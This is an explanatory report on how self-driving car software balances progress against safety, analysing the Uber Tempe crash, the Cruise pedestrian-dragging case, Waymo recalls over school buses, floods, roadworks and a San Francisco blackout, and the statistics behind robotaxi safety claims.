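Researchers have tested safety filters mostly in simulation and on small robots. Companies' cars on public roads follow their own rules about when to give up progress for safety, and some of those rules have failed. Crash investigations and recall filings often describe these failures in enough detail to show whether the software assessed the situation incorrectly, or assessed it correctly but prioritized the wrong goal.

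### One second without braking

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was unhurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign blame, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

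| Time before impact (s) | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | The classification alternates between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The classification returns to "other", now partly in the car's path, and the software plans to steer around her |
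| 1.2 | 43.2 | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Perception and prediction failed first. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, which repeatedly erased the evidence that the woman was crossing. The software also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The car was 74 m away 3.9 s before impact, and braking at 2.7 m/s² from there would have stopped it in time.

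The braking rules then used up most of the time left before the crash. Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her. After that second, the car braked if it could still avoid the collision within both limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

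Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the suppression began. Police calculated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in just under 21 m if the brakes had acted at once. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. Removing only the one-second delay would have achieved little, because the limit of 5 m/s³ on how quickly braking could increase would still have applied, and the car would have hit her at more than 30 mph.

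Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the suppression because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The rule made the ride smoother in the many cases when nothing was there, but made the car less safe in the rare case when someone was. Streetsblog USA (2018) relays two press reports consistent with this. In one, anonymous sources at Uber said the company had tuned the system to react less to unidentified objects. According to the other, Uber was hurrying to offer rides to paying passengers by the end of that year.

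The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors. It also found that Uber had increased the risk by ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable and by switching off the Volvo's own emergency braking. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history and to brake up to its limit to reduce the severity of a collision. It also re-enabled the Volvo's system.

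### A safety manoeuvre as the goal

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two outside reports that Cruise commissioned.

The woman was crossing against the signal at the far side of an intersection. While she walked through the Cruise car's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would have left the lane when it arrived. That prediction was correct, but oncoming traffic then stopped her in the next lane, in front of a Nissan. The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her 2.9 s before the Cruise car did.

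The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 s before the second impact, 21.5 ft (6.6 m) ahead of the car. If the car had braked at that moment, it would not have hit her. It sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Cruise says in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the car "braked aggressively", but according to Koopman's timeline it had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

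The car ran over her and stopped 1.78 s after impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull out of traffic and dragged her about 20 ft (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. It might have continued for 100 ft, but the resistance of her body made a wheel slip, and the software responded by slowing the car to a halt. The software never recognised that she was there, although a side camera showed her legs throughout.

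Cruise's software chose what to do after a collision based on the collision's type and apparent severity. In many cases the car pulled over, and in others it stayed where it was. When a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet, the software mistook the collision for a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering consultancy Exponent found the software also misjudged the woman's location and the car's own position.

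Perception failed first here too. But the car had stopped, and its mistakes would have caused no further injury if it had stayed there. They caused further injury because the car then began a fallback manoeuvre meant to clear the lane. Engineers call the state in which such a manoeuvre ends a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop, and that nothing guarantees the risk is minimal.

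Remote staff connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval before it moved. But a car that waited for approval after every minor bump would block its lane for longer. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 to 100 million miles. Pulling over therefore brings a small benefit fairly often and severe harm very rarely, so road testing is unlikely to reveal the harm in advance. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said the update would have kept the car stationary.

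Regulators objected to the company's conduct as well as the car's driving. According to Cruise's own summary of the outside lawyers' findings, staff played or tried to play a video of the dragging to officials the next day but did not mention the dragging aloud. The lawyers blamed this handling for the order suspending Cruise's operations. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, was also examining whether Cruise's cars drove cautiously enough near people in the road. It had two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and two of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

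### Driving past a stopped school bus

Texas drivers must stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights are flashing. In autumn 2025, cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began stopping for these buses and then driving past them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why. This behavior is the clearest documented case of a goal overriding a stop.

Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. This caused no trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software in a car waiting for a school bus could determine that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and should move on.

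The wrong prediction led to a violation only because the software ranked getting out of the way above waiting. Under the change described in the filing, the car no longer ranks moving out of the way above staying still for the bus. The filing also mentions other improvements without specifying them. With the new ranking, the same wrong prediction should not lead to a violation.

Waymo's recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the update by 17 November 2025. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and noted that its cars could still detect people while passing a bus. Austin's school district was more alarmed. Government Technology quotes the district's letter about a car that passed a stopped bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

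The update did not end the violations, and at least one later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading students. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The error was in the information the car received rather than in how it ranked its goals, although one mistaken answer was enough to make it abandon a correct stop. These findings are preliminary, and Talk1370 reports that the NTSB has since added a violation from 25 March to its investigation.

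On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents, so nobody yet knows how many involved the old conflict between waiting and clearing the way.

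### Floodwater and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Perception worked in this case, but the software evidently responded to the flood with caution when it should have stopped the car.

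Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, kept them away from places and weather in which high-speed roads might flood. The remedy did not change how the cars respond to water. In May the company suspended service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were still entering flooded streets (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026).

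Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 failures at roadworks. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs that they had not recognised. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo says that in the Bay Area cases the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, did not recognise the roadworks, or both, so it is unclear how often the priorities were at fault. Where they were, two safety aims conflicted, and the car entered the roadworks to avoid another hazard.

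The remedy addressed both causes and made the car slow down when it detected possible roadworks. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down.

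California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety. It will lift the ban once Waymo demonstrates effective corrections. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every other market too, and stressed that the incident on Route 101, in which one of its cars tried to overtake a police car that was slowing traffic, had caused no collision or injury. It looks as if the car was pursuing a set speed, but it may equally have failed to recognise what the police were doing.

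Investigators are also examining a crash in which a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. NHTSA (2026) records that the child ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school at drop-off time, and that Waymo reported minor injuries. Even a car that correctly identifies everything it sees can pursue its goal too hard in such a place, by driving too fast given what might be hidden from view. The circumstances NHTSA lists, including other children and a crossing guard, would have justified driving more slowly than the empty road ahead required.

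### Cars that stop and stay stopped

Driverless cars also cause trouble when they stop on the road. On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped mid-ride and held up traffic (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). They blocked major roads and, according to at least one city official, obstructed emergency vehicles (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*). Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the following afternoon. Its spokesperson told Mission Local (2025) that the suspension was partly to keep access clear for emergency crews.

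Waymo's cars are programmed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car would sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm its choice before crossing. According to Waymo, as quoted by Stanford CIS, a sudden spike in these requests created a backlog. This was different from the freezing robot problem, in which a planner finds every route unsafe.

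A backlog can build quickly. Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute and the cars send 15. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes for an answer. On an ordinary day, with 8 requests a minute, the same staff would have no backlog. The check is a sensible precaution when a single car is uncertain, but a power cut causes hundreds of cars to request it at once.

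Stanford CIS observes that some of the stopped robotaxis blocked others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is hard when the system treats each car independently. Waymo eventually had its fleet pull over and park, and returned the cars to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive.

Cruise had similar trouble before its 2023 collision. Koopman describes tension with San Francisco over cars that interfered with emergency crews and caused congestion. Excessive caution can also cause crashes directly. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* concerns cars that braked unexpectedly, sometimes in response to a perceived risk ahead. Someone following closely could hit them from behind.

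### How assertive companies make their cars

After the power cut, Waymo announced an update to help its cars cross dark traffic lights "more decisively" (quoted in *Waymo explains why its robotaxis got stuck during the SF blackout*). The update gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so they need to ask for confirmation less often. The announcement is the most direct public statement here that a company is making its cars readier to proceed. Waymo made the change to address a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

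The school-bus release had a similar effect, though Waymo made no such announcement. In its filing, Waymo describes the release as a change in prediction and does not suggest that it wanted bolder driving. The feature that the release triggered was also meant to help others, by keeping the car from blocking vehicles such as ambulances and buses. Fixing one failure can thus cause the opposite one. A car that stops blocking traffic may drive off when it should wait, and one that asks for help more often may end up stopped at an intersection.

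None of Waymo's three recall reports includes the weights or thresholds that determine when a car proceeds. Outsiders can see that a software release changed the cars' behaviour only after enough cars have done something wrong.

### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo claims that over the miles its cars have driven without a human at the wheel, they have had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers. Potter, who reports these company figures, gives no mileage or confidence interval for them. The figures don't cover freeways separately.

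The confidence interval matters because serious crashes are rare. If the driverless cars had one serious crash over a distance in which human drivers would have had 20, the reduction would be 95%, but with so few crashes the 95% confidence interval would run from 72% to almost 100%. With five crashes instead of an expected 100, the same reduction would have a narrower interval, from 88% to 98%. For the 82% figure, 18 crashes instead of 100 would give an interval from 72% to 89%. Even the low ends of these intervals would be large improvements, provided that the comparison with human drivers is fair.

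NHTSA put Waymo's total at more than 100 million miles by July 2025, with about two million more each week that autumn. Human drivers would have about three fatal accidents in 100 million miles, based on Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' estimate, which works out at about one per 50 million km. That is far too few to measure a reduction in deaths precisely.

In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the Los Angeles Times found from an independent analysis of federal data that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road. The analysis compares Waymo with its own past, not with human drivers. The article adds that Zoox and Tesla also claim to be safer than people, and that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin.

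A low crash rate is good evidence about the safety of the whole system, but it cannot show how the car's pursuit of its goals affects that safety. Software does not get drunk or look at a phone, and those advantages could outweigh a fair number of crashes caused by bad priorities. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and driverless cars have 18. If six of the 18 happened because a car proceeded when it should have waited, driverless cars would still have 82% fewer crashes, but better priorities could prevent a third of those that remain.

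Most of the failures described above would not appear in a crash rate. The school-bus fault affected the fleet for about seven to nine weeks, from mid-September 2025 until the update was complete. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove 14 to 18 million miles in that time, with 12 citations and no collisions. The recall lists the 13 incursions into roadworks as events, not as crashes. If an ambulance loses five minutes behind a stalled robotaxi, the crash statistics do not record the harm to the patient.

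The two groups also drive in different conditions. Waymo stays off roads that may flood and has withdrawn from freeways, so its mileage comes from places it expects its software to handle. Human drivers in the same city go out in storms, in old cars and on every kind of road. Matching the streets and types of crash makes the comparison fairer, but it still measures the combined effect of the sensors, predictions, choice of routes and priorities.

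To isolate the effect of the car's priorities, a company would have to vary only how readily the car proceeds. It could do this in simulation by replaying recorded encounters with different settings and counting violations and delays as well as collisions. The August 2025 release was a rough, unplanned experiment of this kind on public roads, but it changed the car's predictions rather than its priorities.
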